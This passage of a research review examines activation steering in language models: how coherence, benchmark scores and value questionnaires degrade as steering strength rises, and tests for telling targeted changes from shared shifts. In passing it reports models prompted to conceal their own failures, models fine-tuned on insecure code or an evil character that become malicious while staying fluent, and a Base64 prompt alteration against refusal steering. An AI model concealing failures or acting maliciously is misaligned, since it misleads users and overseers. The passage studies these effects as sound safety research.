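Izawa and colleagues blame the collapse on adding the vector to the residual stream, where researchers usually add it. The stream carries the results of all the earlier layers, so a vector taken from it also contains information unrelated to the persona, and adding the vector more strongly amplifies that information too. They therefore looked for where the persona enters the stream.

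Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that gather information from other tokens and add their own results to the stream. For each head, the researchers took the average difference in its output between the persona prompts and the neutral prompts, and compared it with the same difference for the whole attention layer:

contribution of a head = (difference in the head's output) · (difference in the layer's attention output)

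A few heads stood out for every persona: heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. Switching off the high-scoring heads in Qwen made the persona much weaker, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Switching off random heads did not weaken the persona.

The researchers then steered only three heads. They compared this with the usual methods by calculating the average persona score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. They tested twelve conditions per model, adding or removing each of six personas. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 conditions on Qwen and 9 on Llama. When adding humour to Qwen, it scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the standard method. Every method had to meet the same coherence threshold, so weaker steering alone can't explain the improvement.

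All three failures on Llama occurred when the researchers tried to make the model more evil, more sycophantic or more prone to hallucinate. In those cases, adding the vector to the residual stream just after the attention layer worked better. The remedy is also less simple in the larger models Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, because they have such heads in several layers.

Izawa and colleagues scored only the trait they were steering, so it is unclear how steering three heads would affect a value profile. If the unrelated material in the vector causes both garbled text and flattened values, steering three heads should reduce both. If the persona shift itself causes the flattening, the model might still write clean text at steering strengths where its values no longer differ from one another. Loss of coherence would then be a less reliable warning than before, and researchers would have more need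 of a values questionnaire.

### When MMLU falls and the text stays clean

Other experiments found the opposite order. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts telling it to conceal its own failures or to be cold towards people in distress, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. They compared three methods. A fixed vector changes every token equally. Target projection changes only tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest (or cold) side of a boundary, and moves them all to a chosen point on the other side. Mirror projection reflects those tokens across the boundary, so tokens close to it barely move.

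| Condition | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, well-behaved prompt | 94–95 | 82.2 |
| Honesty, fixed vector | 89 | about 69 |
| Honesty, target projection | 87 | 65.8 |
| Honesty, mirror projection | 89 | 78.9 |
| Compassion, fixed vector | 87 | about 75 |
| Compassion, target projection | 91 | 78.3 |
| Compassion, mirror projection | 95 | 82.1 |

Target projection for honesty lowered MMLU by 16 points but coherence by only 8, leaving text that most readers would still call fluent. The three methods for steering honesty produced text of almost the same coherence, but their losses on MMLU ranged from 3 points to 16. Coherence was therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge the model kept. The persona experiments had a similar mismatch, since knowledge was an equally poor guide to coherence there.

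Herbster and colleagues attribute the large loss to the position of the boundary. On Llama, ordinary text such as an exam question falls near the boundary or on the dishonest side of it, so the method altered tokens that needed no correction. They also steered every token, including those in the question, whereas Izawa and colleagues left the question alone. When Herbster and colleagues applied the same fixed honesty vector only to the reply, honesty dropped from 75 to 38 and coherence rose from 89 to 91.

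The choice of doses also affects the comparison. The search for the highest trait score included only settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, so the table could not show a collapse in coherence. At higher doses of the fixed compassion vector, MMLU fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The researchers also recorded several signs that are easier to measure. Under the fixed compassion vector, replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at the highest doses, which anyone can notice without a judge. Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rose with the dose for the fixed honesty vector but was lowest near the chosen dose for the fixed compassion vector and both projection methods. It was calculated from only the first 50 tokens, so it would miss a loop that began later.

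Damage can also grow as a conversation gets longer, even if the dose stays the same. Under the fixed compassion vector, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% over a ten-turn conversation. A questionnaire that starts a new conversation for each item would miss this kind of failure at any dose.

### How much coherence steering costs

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, provides the broadest estimate of how much steering lowers text quality. Bas and Novak steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capitals to imitating Marie Curie, and compared the results with asking for the behaviour in a prompt. Mean coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two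 models they prompted.

These averages cover all trials, not only those at a well-chosen dose, so they probably overstate how much careful steering harms the text. The curves are more informative and show that coherence and relevance declined from the start, even at the low doses where the target trait was still growing stronger.

The best steering coefficient and the coefficient at which quality collapsed both depended on how Bas and Novak built the vector. With more example pairs, they could use larger coefficients before quality declined. The safe coefficient for a loyalty vector built from one sentence pair is therefore a poor guide to the safe coefficient for one built from 200 pairs. The distance between the positive and negative examples is easy to calculate in advance, but it did not usefully predict how well steering worked (the correlation was −0.045 across the 50 behaviours).

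Studies of moral steering often rely on benchmarks alone. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B moral dilemmas in which one option broke a rule such as "do not kill". They then added context that might excuse the violation, for instance by making the hostages the decision-maker's family. Steering at doses from −5 to 5 let them weaken or strengthen this context's effect on the model's choice.

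At the strongest negative doses, the average effect of context reversed, so the excusing details made the model less likely to break the rule. That may be a useful kind of strictness, or the vector may have pushed the model past any sensible reading of the dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer found losses of 1 to 3 percentage points on MMLU, on HellaSwag (a test of choosing plausible continuations) and on ETHICS (a test of agreement with common moral judgements). The ETHICS result is the most relevant because it shows that most ordinary moral judgements survived. But all these tests have fixed answers, and the persona experiments suggest that a model can still score well on such tests when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph.

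### What the existing studies reveal about the order

None of these steering studies reports both untargeted values and coherence over the same series of doses, so it is unknown which deteriorates first. Andersen and Dichas found that NorMistral-7B's answers lost their variety as the dose rose, but they did not score any text at those doses. Yu and colleagues also raised the dose in steps, but they scored only the targeted foundation and MMLU.

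*Model vs. User* comes closest to a joint test, because it has value readings and coherence scores for the same steered conversations. An assistant model talked with a simulated user for ten turns while the researchers steered it towards one side of two trade-offs, universalism against power and self-direction against security. After each turn, a probe on the model's activations scored all ten of Schwartz's values. The table gives the coherence scores when a fixed steering vector and the user both pushed towards the same value.

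| Model | Unsteered | Universalism | Power | Self-direction | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 84 | 86.0 | 61.1 | 87.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 24.5 | 84.8 | 91.0 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93 | 68.1 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 79.3 |

Collapse depended on the direction of steering as well as its strength. Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops when steered towards universalism but wrote fairly well when steered towards power with the same vector, while Qwen3-14B showed the opposite pattern. A threshold strength found in one direction therefore can't be used to predict the threshold in the other, even for the same vector in the same model.

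For values, however, *Model vs. User* reports only the difference between the scores of the two values in each trade-off. A change in that difference could come from either value, and the other eight are left out. Since the probe scored all ten values at every turn, a new analysis of the same conversations could show whether the scores for untargeted values, such as benevolence or tradition, became unusual before the loops started.

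Such an analysis would have limits. The researchers removed the vector before applying the probe, so its scores describe the values in the model's text. If that text is just a repeated phrase, the probe will still return ten scores, as a questionnaire does. The probe also worked much better for some values than for others. In Qwen3-14B, its scores correlated with the labelled strength of a value at 0.76 for security but only 0.05 for achievement, which would make achievement useless as a warning sign.

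In one case from the same experiments, the intended value faded with almost no change in coherence. When a system prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to favour power and the user did too, the model moved back towards universalism by 1.15 standard deviations between the first turn and the last. Its coherence averaged 92.7, almost exactly the unsteered level. This was not a breakdown, because the model was returning to its usual priorities and still writing well.

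Ong and colleagues measured side effects at clean doses, which shows that untargeted scores do move before the text deteriorates. But most of that movement looked like spillover or a shared shift in a working model, so an alarm that responded to it would go off at almost every dose. The usefulness of untargeted scores as a warning depends on whether movements that spillover can't explain also come before the text deteriorates.

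Values might be expected to shift before text quality declines, because a questionnaire answer may depend on a narrow choice between 4 and 5, whereas grammar often leaves only one reasonable next word. If a vector lowers the log-odds of the preferred token by 1, a token with a probability of 50% drops to 27%, but a token with a probability of 99% drops only to 97%. But errors can accumulate over a long reply and not in a single-digit answer, which suggests that the text should fail first. Models that keep their MMLU scores after harmful fine-tuning don't show which fails first under steering, because fine-tuning has no series of doses comparable to steering strengths and MMLU is a poor measure of text quality.

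### A test of lead time

One experiment could decide the question for a given model and vector. The researcher raises the dose in small steps and, at every step, gives the questionnaire and collects some written replies. The vector has to affect the same token positions in both tasks. If it affected only the tokens of the reply, a one-digit answer might escape it almost entirely. Before starting, the researcher writes down how far the sentinel should move at each dose, how much deviation to tolerate, and which coherence score counts as a failure. The lead time is then

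lead = lowest dose at which coherence falls below its threshold − lowest dose at which the sentinel leaves its expected band

A positive lead means the sentinel gave the earlier warning. The numbers in the following example are invented. The target is loyalty, the sentinel is care on the MFQ-30, and the researcher tolerates a deviation of 2 points. The dose is the length of the added vector relative to the activation.

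| Dose | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted care | 30.0 | 29.5 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Observed care | 30.0 | 29.2 | 28.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| Deviation | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −3.7 | −3.6 | −3.2 |
| Coherence | 94 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 83 | 61 | 22 |
| MMLU | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 67 | 67 | 66 |

Care leaves its band at a steering strength of 0.3. With a coherence threshold of 80, the text fails at 0.5, which gives care a lead of 0.2. With a threshold of 90, the text also fails at 0.3 and the lead disappears. The researcher could restore a lead of 0.1 by tolerating only half a point of deviation in care, which would then leave its band at 0.2. MMLU never falls enough to cause concern.

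Either measure can be made to react first in this way, so reacting first means little unless the rate of false alarms is also known. A fair comparison sets both limits to give the same rate of false alarms in sound runs, perhaps 5%. This requires deciding which runs are sound without using either measure, for example with the positive control, in which items are reworded to mean their opposite. The control could also show that both measures react late. If the model stopped distinguishing an item from its opposite at a dose of 0.2, a sentinel that reacted at 0.3, before coherence fell, would still have missed the start of the breakdown.

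The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of doses tested. With a 5% rate at each of the six steered doses, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26% if the doses were independent. Neighbouring doses usually give similar scores, so the actual chance would be lower. Requiring the sentinel to stay outside its band for two doses in a row would reduce it further but would delay the warning.

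One vector isn't enough to establish an order. Suppose a researcher repeats the test with 50 vectors and finds that the sentinel reacts first for 28, coherence reacts first for 12, and both react at the same dose for 10. If neither tended to react first, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur about 2% of the time. This would be fair evidence that the sentinel tends to react first, though weaker if many of the vectors were for closely related values. Even so, for 12 vectors the text would have shown the damage before the questionnaire did. Smaller dose steps might be needed to resolve the 10 ties.

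A test at a single high dose could also miss a breakdown that was obvious at a lower one. In the example, the deviation shrinks from 3.7 points to 3.2 as the dose rises from 0.4 to 0.6, because the broken model's score has settled near 24 while the predicted score keeps falling. At a high enough dose, the two scores would match and the alarm would stop.

### The cost of each check

A questionnaire takes much less computation than judging text on the scale of the persona experiments. The MFQ-30 has 30 items and two attention checks, so asking them all in both scale orders takes 64 one-token answers at each dose. Izawa and colleagues used 1,000 replies for each persona and dose, and a judge had to read every one.

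Herbster and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B wrote a token about every 61 milliseconds on four H100 processors, and that steering added no measurable delay. At that speed, writing 64 digits would take about 4 seconds, plus the time to read the prompts, while writing a thousand 300-token replies one after another would take about 5 hours, plus the time to judge them. Processing many replies at once would shorten the 5 hours considerably.

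Judging the replies takes additional compute. Herbster and colleagues used a reasoning model with 120 billion parameters as the judge and allowed it up to 4,096 tokens for each verdict on a single-turn honesty reply, four times the limit for the reply.

Far fewer than a thousand replies are enough to detect a collapse. For the fixed honesty vector, Herbster and colleagues report a coherence of 89 ± 1.2 from 112 prompts. If the 1.2 is a standard error, single replies have a standard deviation of about 13 points, and the average of 20 replies has a standard error of about 3. Twenty replies would therefore reveal a fall from 94 to 80, and writing them takes about 6 minutes at the same speed. A careful questionnaire should include several wordings of the prompt. Four wordings would bring the total to 256 answers, which would take about 16 seconds.

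The questionnaire takes much less time than generating replies, but 20 replies per dose are practical for most experiments. Saving a few minutes is a poor reason to leave them out while the order in which values, text quality and benchmark scores fail is unknown.

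## Telling a targeted change from a shared shift or breakdown

A steered model may write clear text and score higher on the target value even though the vector does not control that value specifically. The vector may act on something many values share, such as a readiness to talk in moral terms. Comparing the steered model with an unsteered run or a random vector can't reveal this, because neither contains the shared element. A test that Xu and Sun published in October 2026 can detect it. They applied the test to ethical theories instead of moral foundations, but it suits any set of values that a researcher can score on the same answers.

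### The competing-target test

Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. The two theories often agree on what to do. Both might forbid lying to a friend. A Kantian would object that the lie uses the friend as a tool, and a utilitarian that it would do more harm than good. The difference lies in the reasons, so Xu and Sun scored the reasons in each answer and not the verdict. The test has five steps:

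1. Put each moral dilemma to the model with a neutral instruction, which asks for a decision and its reasons, and with instructions that ask for the same under each theory and define it.
2. Record the activations at layer 20 and subtract those for the neutral instruction from those for the theory. The average difference gives a Kantian vector and, by exactly the same method, a utilitarian one.
3. Add each vector while the model answers new dilemmas under the neutral instruction.
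4. Have another model score every answer for both theories, whichever vector produced it. The judge gives 0 to 2 points each for using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it. The total divided by six is the score.
5. Compare the two vectors with each other, not only with the unsteered model.

The comparison uses two quantities. Selectivity is how much further a vector moves its own theory's score than the other theory's score:

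selectivity = change in the target's score − change in the competitor's score

Specificity compares the target's score under its own vector with its score under the competitor's vector:

specificity = target's score with its own vector − target's score with the competing vector

The test averages specificity over the two theories, and the result always equals the average of the two vectors' selectivities. The scores in this example are invented.

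| Condition | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Kantian prompt | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Utilitarian prompt | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.10, but the utilitarian vector raises it almost as much, by 0.08. Specificity is 0.02 for the Kantian theory and 0.01 for the utilitarian one, an average of 0.015, compared with an average of 0.85 for the prompts. The prompts are a positive control, because they show that the model can separate the theories and that the judge can recognise the difference.

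A small estimate from a few dilemmas doesn't prove that the true specificity is small. Xu and Sun therefore set a margin of 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a rubric point and the smallest gain they count as useful. They concluded that a vector pair fell short only if the upper end of the plausible range (a one-sided 95% bound) was below the margin and a permutation test supported the same conclusion. If the range included the margin, they called the result undetermined.

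### Prompts separate the theories and vectors do not

On the first eight dilemmas, prompts separated the theories by 0.74 to 0.98 points in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every vector pair at the main experiment's doses fell below the margin. The table gives average specificity over 32 dilemmas for the prompts and the strongest of those doses, and over eight dilemmas for two larger interventions. A vector's natural length is the length of the average difference before any scaling.

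| Model | Prompts | Theory vectors, main experiment | Theory vectors, twice natural length | Tone vectors, twice natural length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90–0.92 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either raise the matter or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both theories. Instructing the model to reason as a Kantian changed the scores to 1.00 and 0.00. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83 and the answer almost word for word the same.

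That example also points to a weakness in the main experiment. Its largest dose was only a sixth to a half of the natural length, and in 14 of the 15 cases that Xu and Sun checked, the two scores together changed by less than 1/12. Vectors with such small effects can't differ by much, so the larger doses are a fairer test, but their results are less decisive. At the natural length, the estimates were 0.02 to 0.03, but the result was undetermined in two of the three models. At twice that length, OLMo's pair exceeded the margin. Both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more, and the text generated with at least one of them fell outside the quality limits.

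The last column of the table makes the result more convincing. Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way, and at twice the natural length each vector moved answers towards its own tone in all three models. So the method can produce a specific vector, and the test can detect one. The theory vectors are far less specific than the tone vectors at the same relative dose, though the evidence doesn't show that the theory vectors are strictly interchangeable at every dose.

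In the main experiment, coherence and factual accuracy changed by at most a few hundredths of a point, and refusals did not increase. The vectors built from these average differences also stayed within the quality limits at their natural length. A shared shift can therefore happen in a model that still writes well, so good text is not evidence that a vector controls the value it is named after.

The scores depend on a judge, Qwen3.5-27B, whose ratings correlated only weakly with those of a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6 (0.22 to 0.34 for the Kantian score and 0.43 to 0.68 for the utilitarian one). Still, the two judges agreed on the class of every vector pair they both scored in the main experiment. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a judge, because identical answers must receive identical scores. At the highest dose, the two vectors produced identical answers in 5% of pairs in Llama,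 8% in OLMo and 31% in Qwen. In Qwen, most of these answers were the same as the unsteered answer, so they are evidence of no effect more than of a shared effect.

### What the two vectors have in common

Any two vectors are the sum and the difference of a shared part s and a specific part d:

Kantian vector = s + d  
utilitarian vector = s − d

If two vectors have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the specific part makes up (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The cosine was 0.85 to 0.90, so this share was 5% to 8%. For the tone vectors, the cosine was 0.2 to 0.5 and the share was 25% to 40%. Researchers can calculate this share before they steer anything, and a small share is an early warning that the two vectors will have much the same effect.

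The shared part closely resembles the change in activations when an instruction asks for some ethical framework without naming one. It is much less similar to the change from adding a paragraph of filler. Xu and Sun conclude that each vector mostly represents the request to apply a theory, and only faintly which theory to apply. They made each vector by comparing an instruction to apply a particular theory with a neutral instruction, so it includes both the request and the choice of theory.

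The models may still represent the theories separately. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes for five ethical frameworks on six models and found that the frameworks occupied distinct regions of activation space. Probes for deontology worked partly on virtue scenarios, while probes for commonsense morality failed badly on justice scenarios. The probes relied partly on surface features of the test templates, so the regions may be less distinct than they appear. Even if the regions are distinct, a steering vector can miss them when the two sets of examples used to build it differ mainly in something other than ethical theory.

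Using only the specific part d was a weak remedy. At its natural length, d recovered about 10% of the separation that prompts achieve, no more than a random vector of the theory vectors' length. Larger doses recovered 25% to 40% before text quality fell too far. Xu and Sun also replaced the activation of the last prompt token, at every layer, with its activation under the full instruction. This reproduced the prompt's effect on the next word but almost none of its effect on the reasoning that followed. The model apparently keeps attending to the instruction's tokens, which no vector at a single position can replace.

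### Six checks, in order

The competing-target test separates a specific change from a shared one, but two vectors that both break the model would also give similar results, so the test needs other checks alongside it. The order of these checks matters because an early failure makes later results hard to interpret. For example, if the model's answers no longer depend on the questions, a profile that matches a prediction is weak evidence of a targeted change.

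1. Does the model still attend to the items? At every dose, give it the attention items and some items reworded to mean their opposite, with the answer scale in both orders. If it fails, there is no value profile to interpret, however plausible the scores look.
2. Does the movement fit the predicted pattern? Compare each untargeted value with a forecast made before steering, preferably one from the same model. Where vectors for many values are available, also remove the effects common to all of them, as Abootorabi and colleagues did with their transfer matrix.
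3. Does it reverse with the sign of the dose? Steer equally far in both directions and separate the part that follows the sign from the part that doesn't, as in the calculation for Gemma 4.
4. Do random and competing vectors produce it too? Match their length, layer and token positions to those of the vector under test.
5. Do the answers stay differentiated and repeatable? Check that scores still differ between foundations, that answers haven't crowded onto one digit or the ends of the scale, and that sampling the same question again gives a similar answer.
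6. Does free text agree? Score written replies for coherence and, separately, for the values they express. A knowledge test is no substitute, given that the personas Izawa and colleagues steered could ruin a model's text and leave its MMLU score almost intact.

Unlike a steering vector, a persona prompt or fine-tuning can't be applied at a negative dose. For a persona, a character with opposed values can replace the negative dose, and an unrelated character can replace the competing vector. For fine-tuning, the best available control is a copy of the model trained in the same way on matched harmless data.

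The third check can mislead. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes vectors that detect a concept but steer the model away from it. Texts that express the concept score high along the vector, yet adding the vector makes the model express the concept less, and subtracting it makes the model express the concept more. The paper reports such vectors in attention heads of three models, across five concepts, at doses where the text was still sound. The effect often changed steadily with the dose, so these vectors would pass a check that tested only whether the movement reverses.

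An inverted loyalty vector would lower loyalty and could move every neighbouring value against the forecast. A researcher who stopped at the second check would mistake this for breakdown, even though the model was working and only the vector's sign was wrong. A clean reversal is therefore evidence against damage, but the researcher still has to check which way the targeted value moved to confirm that the vector raises the value it is named for. Torop and colleagues also found a way to predict which vectors need their sign flipped, using the response of later attention heads and without generating any text. Flipping those vectors improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

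Random vectors have limits too. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) added a random perpendicular direction to vectors for traits such as politeness, and the steered text changed very little. They argue that this is because many changes to an activation don't affect the output, so infinitely many vectors can have the same effect. Successful steering therefore can't identify the one direction that represents a value. Their most striking case is weaker evidence than this general argument. Two sentiment vectors about 123 degrees apart gave nearly the same classifier scores, but that would also happen if neither had much effect on sentiment.

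A random vector can also shift scores in favour of one moral theory. In the study by Xu and Sun, random vectors of the same length as the theory vectors lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one, which looked like a push towards Kant about a tenth as strong as a prompt's. Telling such a drift from chance requires several random vectors. A competing vector is also needed because it carries both the drift and the shared request.

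### The pattern expected from each explanation

The table sets out what each of the four explanations should produce. They can occur together, and targeted change usually comes with some spillover.

| Check | Targeted change | Spillover | Shared shift | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and reworded items | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the shift is a habit of agreeing | Fails, perhaps in only one scale order |
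| Predicted pattern | Target moves, other values stay within noise | Neighbours follow the target, opposites fall relative to the rest | Many values move together, whatever the target | Scores converge, or answers crowd at the ends |
| Opposite sign | Movement reverses | Movement reverses | Movement usually reverses | Much of the movement stays the same |
| Random vector of equal length | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect, apart from drift | Often similar damage |
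| Competing vector | Different effect | Different effect | Nearly the same effect | Often nearly the same effect |
| Differentiation and repeatability | Remain | Remain | Mostly remain | Decline |
| Free text | Clear, expresses the target | Clear, expresses the target and its neighbours | Clear, favours the target no more than its competitors | Often garbled or off the question, but can stay fluent |

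No single row is enough to tell these patterns apart. For example, a shared shift and breakdown can give the same result with a competing vector, so the researcher needs the other rows to distinguish them. Targeted change and spillover differ only in how far the untargeted values move, so the boundary between them depends on how precisely the researcher can measure those values. Measurement error has no column because it can look like any of these patterns. Repeating the checks with other wordings is the main protection against it.

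### Three cases

The evidence on Gemma 4 after steering towards loyalty is incomplete. Andersen and Dichas report the attention check for the unsteered model and the personas, but not for the steered runs. They also tested no random vectors and scored no free text. The binding foundations rose as predicted, but care and fairness fell by nearly eight points, a drop not expected from the human data. Care and fairness also fell by about five points at the opposite dose. The gap between the highest and lowest foundations shrank from 12.6 points to 3.7.

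Their vectors for the two groups of foundations allow a rough competing-target test. The contrast that Andersen and Dichas calculated for personas is the sum of two specificities, so half of it is the average:

average specificity = contrast / 2

For Gemma 4, this average is 16.3 points with personas, on a scale with a 30-point range, but only 1.0 points with vectors, which is less than a twelfth of the range (2.5 points). The vector average combines two large differences that nearly cancel, 10.8 for the individualizing foundations and −8.7 for the binding ones, because the binding vector lowered all five scores below those under the individualizing vector. Xu and Sun average over both targets because the individualizing figure alone could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. Gemma 4 best fits partial breakdown, with a small underlying shift towards the binding foundations.

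GPT-4o trained on insecure code does not fit any one column. It returned the correct digit in all 300 trials of a table-lookup task, so it could still follow the answer format, but this doesn't show that it was reading the moral items properly. Costa and Vicente found that the share of its role-play answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. The share also rose to 48% after training on secure code, so a little over half of the increase doesn't depend on harmful content. On a personality questionnaire, however, the share rose from 30% to 60% with insecure code but was 27% with secure code.

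Repeatability gives a clearer sign of damage. Costa and Vicente counted the cases where a character's repeated answers to the same question were at least four points apart on a scale from 0 to 5. They found 109 among 3,000 combinations of character and question in the copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code, two in the copy trained on secure code and none in the original. The insecure-code copy's open-ended replies stayed coherent, but their alignment score, a judge's rating of how well-behaved they were, fell from 93 to 68. The secure-code copy scored 96. Training on insecure code had made GPT-4o behave worse and had also weakened its ability to give graded, stable answers in character. Both measures were needed to judge the damage, because the questionnaire alone would have exaggerated it and the coherence score would have missed it.

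The vectors for ethical theories are the clearest example of a shared shift, though a weak one. A working Kantian vector should raise the Kantian score and lower the utilitarian score, as the prompts did. Instead, the vectors moved both scores alike, and the text did not break down. The component shared by the vectors, applied alone, pushed answers towards Kantian reasoning in all three models, but its effect clearly exceeded that of a random vector only in OLMo. Much of the movement in Llama and Qwen may therefore be the drift that any large disturbance causes.

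### The original profile is not a standard of correctness

All of these comparisons use the unsteered model as the baseline, and one could object that this treats its values as the right ones. Gemma 4's unsteered care score was near the maximum, perhaps because the model learned in training to agree with kind statements. Its distance from the Norwegian average also depends on the order of the answer scale, and Andersen and Dichas can't tell which order is closer to the model's actual profile. If the baseline is partly an artefact, a departure from it may be an improvement.

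The checks don't require the original profile to be correct, although the objection is right about what a profile means. Any profile, including the unsteered one, must meet the requirements for attention, differentiation and repeatability. The forecast and the sign reversal use the original only as a baseline for measuring movement. Sometimes the intervention produces the more trustworthy profile. Qwen3-8B, for example, reliably passed the attention check on the reversed scale only when it answered as an ordinary Norwegian, so returning it to its original scores would not repair anything.

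The objection does rule out using distance from the original model as a measure of damage. A model that moved from extreme loyalty to a moderate view would change a lot but might still answer every question sensibly. If a model's answers instead flattened to nearly the same value, close to its old average, the measured change would be small despite the damage.

### A real change can also be harmful

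Another objection is that these checks for breakdown may falsely reassure people, because a model that had become consistently cruel could pass all six. The models that Su and colleagues trained on an evil character's replies suggest that a model can become malicious without general damage. High repeatability then makes the problem worse, because the model will act on its new values more reliably.

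Passing the checks therefore means only that the profile is worth interpreting. Judging whether its values are acceptable requires separate evidence, such as the alignment scores that Costa and Vicente collected. Breakdown may only make a model useless, but it can be dangerous if users keep trusting fluent answers that no longer depend on their questions.

Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so a user who receives moral advice from a steered model can't see the intervention. Xu and Sun mention this added risk in their discussion of ethics. Comparing the vector with its competitors can reveal what else the vector changes, but not whether anyone should use it.

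### Thresholds that are still arbitrary

Several of these checks depend on cut-offs that researchers chose by convention or by eye. The margin of 1/12 is the smallest useful gain on one particular rubric, and a different rubric would give a different margin. At the strongest dose in the main experiment, the upper bounds over all 32 dilemmas were 0.035, 0.028 and 0.012, so the vectors would have failed to reach even a margin half as large. The choice of margin could matter at larger doses, where some results were undetermined.

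Venkatesh and Kurapath treat two vectors as equivalent if their effects differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations, a common convention for a negligible effect. When they tested 50 random directions per trait, the average difference was 0.24 to 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama, but they did not regard this as a breakdown of equivalence. The usual tests of discriminant validity, which *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* criticises, have no principled cut-off either.

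The choice of cut-off can greatly change how many steering methods pass a test, as *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The benchmark has three gates, which test control of the target behaviour, preservation of general ability and robustness to altered prompts. The researchers inspected development data and chose cut-offs that seemed conservative. To pass the robustness gate, a method had to retain at least 80% of the target answer's average probability under the worst alteration. On questions about refusal, one of eight combinations of model and method passed. Three would have passed with a cut-off of 75%, and none with a cut-off of 85%.

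The single success is also weaker than its label suggests. In Gemma-7B, the target answer's probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48 when Ding and colleagues encoded the question in Base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. The questions had two options, so guessing would give 0.50. The method had little control over the answer before the encoding and none after it, but it still passed because 0.48 is 83% of 0.58. A threshold on a ratio needs to account for chance, and so would any rule about how much of a value profile must remain after steering.

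For other checks, nobody has established what share of a movement must reverse when the steering sign flips, how close the five foundation scores can come before they count as flat, or how often repeated answers may disagree. Researchers could derive provisional limits from the unsteered model by varying the wording and the scale order, then report whether their conclusion changes when they tighten or loosen those limits. For Gemma 4, reversing the scale alone moved care by about 3.4 points, so the unsteered model would fail any tighter limit on care.
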